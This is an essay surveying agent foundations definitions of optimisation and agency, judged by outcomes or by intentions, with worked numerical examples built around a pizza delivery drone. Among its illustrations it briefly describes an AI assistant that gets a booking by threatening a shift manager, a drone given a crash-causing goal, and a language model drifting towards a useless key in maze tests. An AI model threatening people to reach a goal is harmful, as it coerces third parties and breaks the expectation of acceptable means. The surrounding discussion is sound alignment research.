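# Defining optimisation and agency in AI systems by outcomes or by intentions

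## What the two kinds of definition judge

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for account to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects. The account would let people answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely. Researchers have proposed many definitions of "agent" and of the related word "optimiser", which roughly means a system that pushes the world towards some states rather than others.

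Most of these definitions are based on either outcomes or intentions. An outcome-based definition judges a system by the results it produces in its actual environment, or would produce if that environment changed in stated ways. An intention-based definition judges a system by the goals it pursues, given what it believes. The two usually agree about a competent system with accurate beliefs, but they differ when the system is mistaken or lucky.

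*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written for mathematicians, gives an example of a system with a mistaken belief. A delivery drone has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. On an outcome-based definition, the drone does not optimise for delivery, at least in this case. If anything, it optimises for putting pizzas on highways, since it would reach the same spot from other starting points and in other winds. On an intention-based definition, it pursues delivery well, because no other flight plan looks better on its map.

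In the reverse case, the drone's goal is to drop things on the highway, but its map mislabels the customer's yard as the highway, so the customer gets the pizza. Someone who looks only at this result cannot tell the drone from a good one until the next order, when the map is right about the house and the drone drops the pizza on the highway.

### The same case in numbers

Stating the disagreement exactly requires a few terms. The environment is everything outside the system that its actions can affect and that produces its observations. A history is the record of what the system has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, for every history. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A prior assigns probabilities to possible worlds before any observation. Expected utility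 is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the drone hovers over the spot that its map marks as the yard. Below it is either the yard or, if the map is wrong, the highway. The utility function gives 10 to a pizza dropped in the yard, −100 to one dropped in traffic and 0 to one carried home. The drone's prior probability is 0.95 for the yard and 0.05 for the highway. Dropping the pizza then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, compared with 0 for carrying it home, so a drone that maximises expected utility drops it. The highway is in fact below, so the actual utility is −100.

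With a camera on board, histories start to matter. Say the camera picks up headlights nine times in ten over a highway and one time in ten over a yard. If it does, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, raises the probability of the highway from 0.05 to about 0.32. Dropping the pizza now has an expected utility of about −25, and the drone should go home. Here is how three policies compare:

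| Policy | Expected utility under the drone's prior | Expected utility with the highway below |
|---|---|---|
| Always drop the pizza | 4.5 | −100 |
| Drop it unless the camera shows headlights | 8.05 | −10 |
| Always carry it home | 0 | 0 |

The camera policy is best under an intention-based definition, which uses the middle column. An outcome-based definition uses the right-hand column, where the best policy is for the drone never to deliver anything.

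That second verdict looks silly because it scores the policies on a single street. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines machine intelligence by outcomes, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Scoring the policies across a city where the map is right at 95 addresses in 100 would change the figures in the right-hand column to those in the middle one. The two kinds of definition agree when the prior matches the actual frequencies. In a city where half the labels are wrong, a drone with the same prior would still follow the camera policy and average −0.5, slightly worse than staying at home.

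Levine's notation puts the difference in one place. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning a complete course of events that includes what the agent cannot see, and let $u(\tau)$ be its utility. Let $Q_\pi$ be the probabilities that the agent's own model of the world gives to trajectories if it follows policy $\pi$. An expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)].$$

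We write $P_\pi$ for the probabilities that the actual environment gives to trajectories under the same policy. Replacing $Q_\pi$ with $P_\pi$ scores the system by its results, and much of the disagreement between the two kinds of definition is about which of the two to use.

The account of outcome-based definitions above mentions stated changes because such a definition is incomplete until someone says which changes count. A thermostat keeps a room warm very reliably, so judged by its results in an ordinary house, it is an excellent optimiser of temperature. Levine proposes wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. If rewirings like this count, the thermostat is a poor optimiser.

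"Belief" and "goal" are technical terms here, and the arithmetic doesn't require the drone to have an inner life. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats a belief as any state that represents how the world is, and a desire as one that represents a state to be brought about, or that ranks such states or assigns them utilities. The pairing of beliefs and goals is older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Anscombe and Davidson held early on that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which typically combines a goal with the agent's view of how to attain it. Formal versions represent the goal as a utility function and the agent's view as a prior or world-model.

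### What counts as evidence

A researcher can study a system from outside, by watching what it does, or from inside, by examining its code or internal activity. This distinction is separate from the one between outcome-based and intention-based definitions, because researchers can look for goals with either method. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, sort attempts to detect goals into behavioural and mechanistic ones, according to the evidence they use.

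Behaviour alone can be evidence about aims. If the drone is given a corrected map and its drop point moves to the yard, that is good evidence that its goal was delivery all along. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by the agent's own beliefs and prove that a purely behavioural test identifies the same intentions, provided the agent responds optimally to every intervention on its environment. This condition is demanding, and a drone that keeps flying to the wrong place does not meet it.

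A single flight reveals little about a drone's goal. A drone above the highway may have the goal of making a delivery and a bad map, or the goal of causing a crash and a good map. More generally, Levine states that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Some environments make the goal even harder to infer. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for a mouse looking for cheese, so random wandering is perfectly consistent with the hypothesis that the mouse is looking for cheese.

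Internal evidence need not involve beliefs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so on their definition the optimiser is the human who designed it. An algorithm that trains a neural network does qualify, because it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well, and it needs no beliefs about the world to do so.

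The search definition therefore includes only half of an intention-based definition, since it requires an objective but not beliefs. It is also not outcome-based. The drone is an optimiser if it plans its route by comparing candidate flights against a stored objective, even if the pizza lands in traffic, but not if it looks up routes in a fixed table, even if it delivers every pizza on time.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the wrong map inside a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through grid mazes written as text. It was given the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The researchers first scored each move against the best routes on the true grid. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations to decode whether the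 model represented each cell as a wall, open space, its own position or the goal. Finally, they scored the moves again against the best routes on the decoded map.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded grid. The share ranged from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in the most maze-like. On this reading, many of the moves that an outcome score counts as failures were sensible but based on an inaccurate grid.

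This reading is uncertain because the probe identified only about 70% of cells correctly, so some errors attributed to the model's map may come from the probe. With only four moves to choose from, some wrong moves would also match a faulty map by chance. When the researchers altered activations one layer at a time at the positions where the probe reads the map, the model's choices did not change. The researchers could decode a map there, but they did not show that the model uses it to choose moves.

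In the same experiments, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. A bad map does not obviously explain this. The researchers conjecture that the task in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The moves alone do not show whether that amounts to a second goal or to a false belief about what keys are for.

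A system may still be an agent despite such difficulties. If people can explain a system well by attributing beliefs and goals to it, List takes that as evidence that it really is an agent, much as a driving licence indicates the ability to drive but is not the ability itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sometimes treats the same fact as the definition of agency. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical, and hold that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is granularity, since it is unclear whether a mouse's goal is to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stave off hunger. They argue that examining a system's internals does not remove the problem.

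The difficulty of telling two goals apart is a good reason to distrust any single measurement, but it does not show that there is no fact about which goal a system has. There plainly is such a fact for a drone whose engineers wrote down its utility function. Sceptics who doubt that such a fact exists have a stronger case when a system acquired its goals in training, because nobody wrote those goals down.

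*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) draws a related distinction in similar words, between outcome alignment and execution alignment. An AI assistant that books the table its user wanted by threatening the shift manager achieves the right outcome through bad execution. An outcome-based definition can cover both outcome and execution, because both are part of what actually happened. A utility function defined over whole trajectories can assign low utility to the threat as easily as to a failed booking.

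### Why a proof needs a definition

Researchers want these definitions in mathematical form largely so they can prove things about AI systems, since a proof needs a precise statement of the property to be proved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes that aim for AI guaranteed to meet its specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. *My research agenda in agent foundations* argues for starting from theory because people may get only one chance to build a safe AI, whereas other sciences learn from prototypes.

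According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), such a guarantee requires a safety specification, which states the property; a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; and a verifier, which produces the proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Proving that an AI will never act in a way that may plausibly cause harm to a human, for example, requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and neither is easy to define. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, for instance that the drone never releases its load while the camera shows headlights. To check that no pizza lands in traffic, the verifier needs a description of the street.

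A valid proof of the wrong property is a real hazard. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. The fault is in how the tool's task was defined, not in the logic.

Whether a definition judges outcomes or intentions determines what a guarantee has to prove. An outcome-based guarantee for the drone might be that the probability of a pizza landing in traffic is below one in a million. The proof holds relative to the verifier's world model, so if the verifier uses the drone's own map and the map is wrong, the proof can be valid and the pizza can still land on the highway. An intention-based guarantee might be that the drone's policy is the best available according to a given utility function and prior. Paul Christiano's intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what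 its operator wants, concerns a property of this sort. A verifier can prove such a property of the drone without knowing anything about the street, so the proof gives no assurance about where the pizza will land.

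## Measuring optimisation by results

An outcome-based definition needs some way to grade results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about risks from advanced AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that takes two inputs. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline, which gives each outcome a share of the space of possibilities and can be a plain count. To score a result, find the total share of the outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, and take minus its logarithm in base 2:

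$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 B(\{x' : x' \succeq x\}).$$

Here $x$ is the outcome reached, $x' \succeq x$ means that $x'$ ranks at least as high as $x$, and $B$ is the baseline share. The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target.

Suppose the pizza drone serves a neighbourhood of 1,024 equal cells, ranked by their distance from the customer's door. The drone drops the pizza in the fourth-closest cell. Four cells, including that one, are at least as good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The closest cell would score 10 bits and the farthest would score 0.

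Suppose that, for the drone whose map mislabels the highway, the highway spot is the cell farthest from the door. If we rank the cells by closeness to the door, the drone's flight scores 0 bits. If we rank them by closeness to the highway spot, the same flight scores 10. The formula doesn't determine which ranking to use. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, accepts this and treats the ranking as an input. Altair also avoids calling it a preference ranking, because it can describe things without preferences, such as space probes that land on a cratered planet and roll to the bottom of the craters.

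A high score can also be luck. A drone that drops pizzas on random cells averages about 1.44 bits, and one drop in 256 scores 8 bits or more. Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable such a good result would be without an optimiser, and concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the post pointed out that the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the result would be with an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

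*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) removes much of the luck by scoring an action on the average number of bits over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As with expected utility, the score of the drone with the bad map depends on whether those probabilities are the actual frequencies or the drone's own estimates. The post uses the beliefs of whoever is choosing the action.

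### Choosing the baseline

The count of 1,024 cells was one choice of baseline among many. Here is the same drop, in the fourth-closest cell, scored against four of them:

| Baseline | Chance of doing at least this well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell in the neighbourhood is equally likely | 4 in 1,024 | 8 bits |
| Every cell is equally likely in a city of 1,024 such neighbourhoods | 4 in 1,048,576 | 18 bits |
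| The drone loses power over the house, and the pizza falls in one of the 16 closest cells | 4 in 16 | 2 bits |
| An ordinary autopilot reaches the best four cells half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

Each row answers a reasonable question, but "how much did the drone optimise?" does not specify which one. Altair makes a similar point about a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. The baseline might spread the samples evenly over all the space between the two planets, or only over the orbits that the rocket's fuel allows. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is and the lower its score.

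Yudkowsky suggests that people shift the baseline without noticing. When a solution is obvious to people, it seems probable to them, so they give little credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. In 2008 he gave this as one reason many people thought AI had made no progress.

A critic commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, yet both tacos score the same if the baseline counts all possible states equally. A baseline fitted to each place would give the desert taco more bits, but it requires working out how likely a taco is in each place by default, which the critic thinks is nearly the whole problem. The critic also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but their scores differ enormously.

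I think this second complaint asks the measure to do a job it was not built for.

The formula measures how small a target the system hit, not the effort it took, but this omission matters in practice. Another commenter noted that the formula leaves out the number of attempts, so a drone that drops 256 pizzas at random and keeps the best result will typically score about as well as one that places a single pizza carefully.

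A deeper worry is that the baseline depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knew everything about the drone would find none of its deliveries surprising, and a commenter argued that for such a person nothing would ever be an optimiser. The reply in the same discussion was that what matters is how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. This answers the objection, but someone still has to specify what the world would be like without the optimiser.

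Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, tries to measure entropy without relying on an observer's beliefs. The post replaces the usual entropy of a state, which depends on a probability distribution, with the state's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of the state. This length depends on the choice of computer, but only slightly for realistic choices, according to work the post cites. A gas with all its particles in one place has a short description whatever anyone believes about it.

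The resulting quantity measures a system's capacity to optimise, such as the free memory a device has for recording the positions of gas particles while it sorts them. It does not rank outcomes, since a pizza exactly in the middle of the highway may have as short a description as one exactly on the doorstep.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking orders outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another, so it can't always settle a choice between actions with uncertain results. Suppose that five states, A to E, run from worst to best, and that the system is in C. One action leads to B with probability 0.3 and to D with probability 0.7. Another leads to A with probability 0.4 and to E with probability 0.6. Altair used this pair in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* to show that choosing between gambles requires numerical values. If the states are worth 0,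 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions average 2.4. The ranking stays the same if E is worth 5 instead of 4, but the second action is then better. It also stays the same if A is worth −1 instead of 0 and E is still worth 4, but the first action is then better.

Yudkowsky's measure does rank the two actions. With the five states equally likely in the baseline, the first action averages about 1.02 bits and the second about 1.39. But this ranking uses bits as a utility function, and the differences in bits between states come from the baseline, not from how much better one state is than another. The second action would still score higher if A were a pizza in traffic.

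*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that in an uncertain environment, measuring optimisation turns into maximising a reward, which casts doubt on using a ranking alone. Altair thinks utilities belong to agents, which have to choose between gambles, whereas natural selection and a ball rolling downhill make no such choices. This is a fair defence of using the ranking to describe what a system has already done, but it is little help to someone deciding which of two drones to fly.

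Time raises a similar difficulty. Without numbers, nobody can average the quality of the states that a system passes through. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* discusses the alternatives. One can judge the state at a fixed moment, but the choice of moment is arbitrary. One can take the worst, median or best state along the way, but that choice is also arbitrary, and judging by the worst state rewards a system for merely preventing decline. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude any system that accepts a loss now for a gain later, such as a drone that flies away from the customer to get round a tower.

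*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities in the measure, but a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so it should leave the score unchanged too. The post's attempt sets the worst outcome's utility to zero and calculates what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

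The rescaling doesn't change that fraction, but the fraction depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome never happens. If three outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely in the baseline, reaching the best one scores about 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero raises the score to about 1.58 bits. The post also examines a construction by John Wentworth that turns maximising expected utility into minimising the length of a description. Under that construction, doubling every utility doubles the number of bits. The post ends without settling on a measure.

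### Systems that recover from disturbance

Yudkowsky measures optimisation by the outcome reached, while Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers whether the system would still have reached it if disturbed. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it is the builders, the bricks and the site together.

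One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate $x$, starting at 1, and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is lowest where $x^2 = 2$. At $x = 1$ the slope is −4 and the step size is 0.001, so the next estimate is 1.004, and so on up to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the slope there is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program descends back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if a value were overwritten like this while they were running.

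Flint takes the basin to include every number that the computer can store, but with the code as printed, the basin is smaller. Overwriting the estimate with −1 makes the program converge to the negative root. A value of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero, and a value of 100 makes the next estimate about −3,899, after which the estimates diverge. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, but it shows that claims about a basin need checking even for a program of a few lines.

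Another example is a ball in a valley. Wherever the ball starts, and however someone pushes it, it ends up at the bottom, so the ball and valley together are an optimising system. The system is weak, because a barrier across the slope would stop the ball. A system that also includes a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. Billiard balls bouncing round a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

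The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way. Flipping a sign in its code could make it push the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change gives the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. A ball and valley without the robot don't have this property, and Flint suggests that it may point towards the concept of an agent.

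For the drone, however, retargetability covers both changes of belief and changes of goal. Correcting the drone's map moves its target from the highway to the yard, and so does replacing a goal of causing crashes with a goal of delivering pizzas. Both are small edits to memory that leave an equally robust system with a new target, and Flint's definition does not distinguish them. Flint would probably not mind, having warned against looking for a central mind with intentions in every optimising system. Flint's favourite counterexample is a tree, which grows back after being cut down to the stump, although no part of it is in charge.

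Requiring the target set to be small brings back the problem of the baseline, because "small" presupposes a way of measuring size. The problem is sharper in physics because the underlying laws of motion are reversible. As Daniel C explains, this means two different exact states of a closed system can never become the same exact state. Balls released from opposite sides of a valley come to rest at the same spot, but friction leaves a different pattern of heat in the ground each time, so only the range of possible positions for the ball has narrowed.

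Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty from it but must add at least one bit somewhere else, perhaps to a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the target is small only when measured over the variables that someone has decided to care about.

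#### Narrowing and information

A 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd connects this kind of narrowing to what a controller can observe. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be under any of four cups in a circle, and a controller can move it round by any number of cups. If the controller has no information about where the marble is, all four cups remain equally likely whatever it does. If a sensor shows which half of the circle the marble is in, the controller can make sure it ends up in a chosen half. That leaves two possible cups, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller can see exactly where the marble is, it can remove both bits.

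In general, the reduction in uncertainty is at most the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve, plus the information that the controller's action carries about the starting state. So if a system reduces uncertainty by more than any blind controller could, its actions must have depended on its surroundings. This falls far short of showing that the system has beliefs, since a thermostat's output also carries information about the room. The theorem also takes no account of goals, as a controller that always put the marble under the wrong cup would reduce uncertainty just as much. There are versions of the theorem for a stated goal distribution, which add a correction term to the inequality.

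#### Is a rolling ball really an optimiser?

Many readers will object to a definition that counts a ball rolling into a valley as optimisation. *Defining optimization*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, lists this problem among its difficult cases, and the group says it tends to accept the conclusion. On this view, the ball is a boring case of optimisation, and agents provide the interesting ones. Dovetail also says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. The group itself calls a system optimising if it moves up a given ranking of states, which is broader than Flint's definition because the system need not recover from disturbance.

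A critical review of Flint's essay argues that his definition of optimisation draws the boundary in the wrong place for AI safety. Bacteria optimise for infection, and self-reinforcing climate warming optimises for higher temperatures, but these risks call for different solutions from AI. The reviewer thinks Flint's definition omits learning, and defines agency as optimisation plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in.

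This seems right for agents. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley because of that valley's shape, while a good delivery drone can learn its way around a new city. *Universal Intelligence* includes the same requirement by scoring an agent across many environments. Flint's broader category is still useful, though, because a system can do a lot of damage by reliably returning to a bad state, whether or not it ever learns anything.

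### Taking the system away

Flint's definition applies to a whole arrangement, such as the drone and the neighbourhood together, but people usually want to know whether one part of it, such as the drone, is an optimiser. The obvious test is to compare what happens with and without that part. A system then optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be if the system did not exist or if someone scrambled its parts at random. A summary of Yudkowsky's post, reprinted in 2012, describes his measure in nearly the same way, with the world without the system as the baseline.

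The drone passes the removal test, since without it there is no delivery. Many things that are not optimisers also pass. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues exclude because it runs no search. If the cap is removed, or replaced with a randomly deformed piece of plastic, the water is much more likely to spill or evaporate, so by this test the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle.

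Yudkowsky attaches a condition to his measure that might exclude the cap. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" already fully describes its behaviour. Similarly, "it is a rigid object of this shape" covers everything the cap does. But the condition does not exclude Filan's other example, the human liver. A person without a working liver cannot earn money, so the liver passes the test for the goal of a high bank balance, and we have no short mechanical description of a liver to use instead of one that mentions goals.

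The removal test is too broad because it counts anything a result depends on as optimising for that result. People need their livers for nearly everything they do, so the test would count a miser's liver as optimising for savings. If the same liver were transplanted into a gambler, the test would count it as optimising for bets, even though the liver had not changed.

Flint argues that the capped bottle is not an optimising system, because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule moved outside shows no tendency to return. In the liver case, Flint agrees that the person together with the economy is an optimising system, since the person will get round many obstacles to making money. But Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimiser, because it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting,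 or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car.

A drawback of that answer is that some systems, including Flint's robot, do divide cleanly into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. An engineer deciding which component of a large AI system to examine needs to know where the division falls. Altair, in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), suggests finding it by experiment in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The experimenter changes some cells, runs the grid again and checks whether the optimisation survives. If changing certain cells destroys it, the optimiser is located in those cells.

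Altair notices one flaw: a change in an empty region could create the equivalent of an asteroid that flies in and wrecks everything, even though the empty region was hardly part of the optimiser. Another flaw is that the method would include a person's liver in the money-making optimiser, because damage to the liver destroys the person's ability to earn. The method finds the parts that optimisation needs, which can include parts that do no steering.

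A comment on the same draft proposes a better explanation of why the cap isn't an optimiser, which is that it doesn't do anything new to keep the water in when its surroundings change. The same explanation applies to the liver. If the owner's employer goes bankrupt, the owner looks for another job, while the liver carries on as before.

#### The Go player with a master behind him

The cap and the liver pass the removal test without being optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (Filan, 2024) describes the opposite case, an optimiser that fails the test. The case is based on a thought experiment about moral responsibility. A woman decides to shoot a man and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible.

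In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing the ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing terribly. If Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%, removing Filan raises his side's chances from 60% to 99%. By the removal test, he is not optimising to win, and if anything he is optimising to lose, which is absurd. If Shin were not there, the same player making the same moves would pass the test.

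On Yudkowsky's measure, if nobody stands behind Filan and random moves would win one game in a million, a win scores about 20 bits. Including Shin in the baseline reduces the score to about 0.015 bits, even though Shin never touched the board.

Filan thinks that Flint's definition correctly counts him as optimising to win, at least against a weaker opponent. This is plausible, because the game moves towards a win from many different positions and recovers from setbacks. But Flint's definition applies to the whole system. Including Shin makes the system even more robust, and raises the question of whether Filan or the pair of them is the optimiser. Flint declined to answer that sort of question about the liver. Filan's verdict follows only if the system includes Filan, the board and the opponent but not Shin.

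Martín Soto replied that he was not convinced by Filan's counterexample. If Filan only wanted his side to win, he failed to optimise for that by playing on instead of letting Shin play. But if he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, he may have been optimising very well. Whether a system optimises therefore always depends on the goal in question. The removal test supports Soto's point about the revised goals, since Filan has no chance of winning by himself if he is removed.

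Any behaviour counts as excellent optimisation for the goal of doing exactly that, so Soto requires goals to be simple in some background language, such as ordinary human concepts. He also admits that the reply does not account for the fact that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. A player who only wants his side to win, and who believes he is alone, makes no error of judgement by carrying on. Like the drone whose map left out a highway, he lacks relevant information. Soto therefore evaluates the player's choices by the player's own probabilities, which means the definition is no longer purely outcome-based.

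### Targets chosen after the fact

A general objection to measuring optimisation by results is that any system can be assigned the goal of "doing exactly that", whatever it does. A rock, for example, would count as optimising for staying where it is. If someone ranks the possible outcomes afterwards and puts the actual one first, the system gets the highest possible score, which is 10 bits when there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes.

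Flint's definition rules out some trivial targets without requiring that goals be simple. It excludes outcomes that a system reached only once. The balls on a billiard table come to rest in some arrangement, but if someone nudges one of them they come to rest in another, so the first arrangement was not a target. The definition also excludes the rock, whose target set is no smaller than its basin. But it still allows some trivial targets. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, and does so again if someone reheats it, so room temperature counts as a target.

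Yudkowsky answers the objection by counting the bits needed to state the target. Suppose a coin comes up in some irregular sequence over 30 flips. Explaining the flips by saying that a mind wanted exactly this sequence makes the description longer, because specifying what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, and asserting that there is a mind takes a few more. Attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if stating the goal and the system's power makes the whole description of events shorter.

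The second condition is that no description that leaves out the goal works equally well. The coin that always lands heads fails this condition. Yudkowsky says that it is useful to talk of optimisation when people can predict the narrow final outcome but not the steps towards it. For example, a passenger may be unable to guess which way the driver will turn at each junction but still be sure of reaching the airport.

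This is a test of usefulness to an observer. Yudkowsky grants that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the human wants. This dependence on the observer is a drawback for anyone who wants optimisation to be a physical property of a system, like its mass, but less of one for people trying to predict an AI that they cannot simulate in their heads.

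Altair calls the objection a solved problem, but that claim is too strong for the work behind it. *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) repeats that the equations accept any ranking as the target. *Draft: Inferring minimizers* (2023) describes a proposal to use Kolmogorov complexity to tell whether optimisation is really present, but says that the case for it is so far an argument by analogy. It then covers only the case Altair considers easy. Dovetail, more cautiously, doubts that the objection is a serious threat but holds that a good definition has to say clearly why it isn't.

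In practice, the best protection against choosing a target after seeing the result is more data. Yudkowsky suggests using part of the evidence to work out what a system is aiming at and how powerful it is, and then checking whether those conclusions predict the rest. One pizza on the highway is consistent with many guesses about the drone's target, but the results of 50 orders to 50 addresses will rule out most of those guesses.

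## Inferring a goal from behaviour

A guess about a drone's target is useful if it predicts the drone's later flights. Dennett based an account of goals on this idea. He distinguishes two ways of predicting an object's behaviour. One, the physical stance, is to work from the laws of physics and what the object is made of. The other, the intentional stance, is to treat the object as a rational agent and work out what it will do from its supposed beliefs and desires. On this account, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does.

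*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which contains a neural network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

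Hubinger and colleagues would not call that network an optimiser, because it runs no search, even though the intentional stance works very well for predicting its behaviour.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two families of explanation. One treats the system as a "device", a rule that maps its past inputs and outputs directly to its next output. The other treats it as an "agent", a utility function together with a policy that usually takes the best action according to that function.

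Every explanation gives some probability to the recorded actions. The observer averages these probabilities over all the devices, weighting each device by its prior probability, and calls the result $M_d$. The same average over agents is $M_g$. If the observer starts with even odds between the two families, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The test world was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the researchers moved a triangle along various paths. A device responds only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than $10^{14}$ possible rule tables. An agent knows the layout of the grid and aims to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$,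 and the observer averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

Suppose the pizza drone flies ten cells in a straight line through open air. Each move is the only best one for reaching one particular house of the four, and a bad one for reaching the other three. An agent heading for that house makes ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11, averaged over $\varepsilon$. The house has a weight of one quarter, so $M_g$ is about 1/44. The devices start with the four moves weighted equally, which gives the same flight a probability of 1/286. The probability that the drone is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

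Now suppose the observer's list has 100 houses, with all the others behind the drone. $M_g$ falls to about 1/1,100, and the probability that the drone is an agent falls to about one in five, although the flight hasn't changed.

The table below gives the results for the triangle. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family assigned to the path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

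| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
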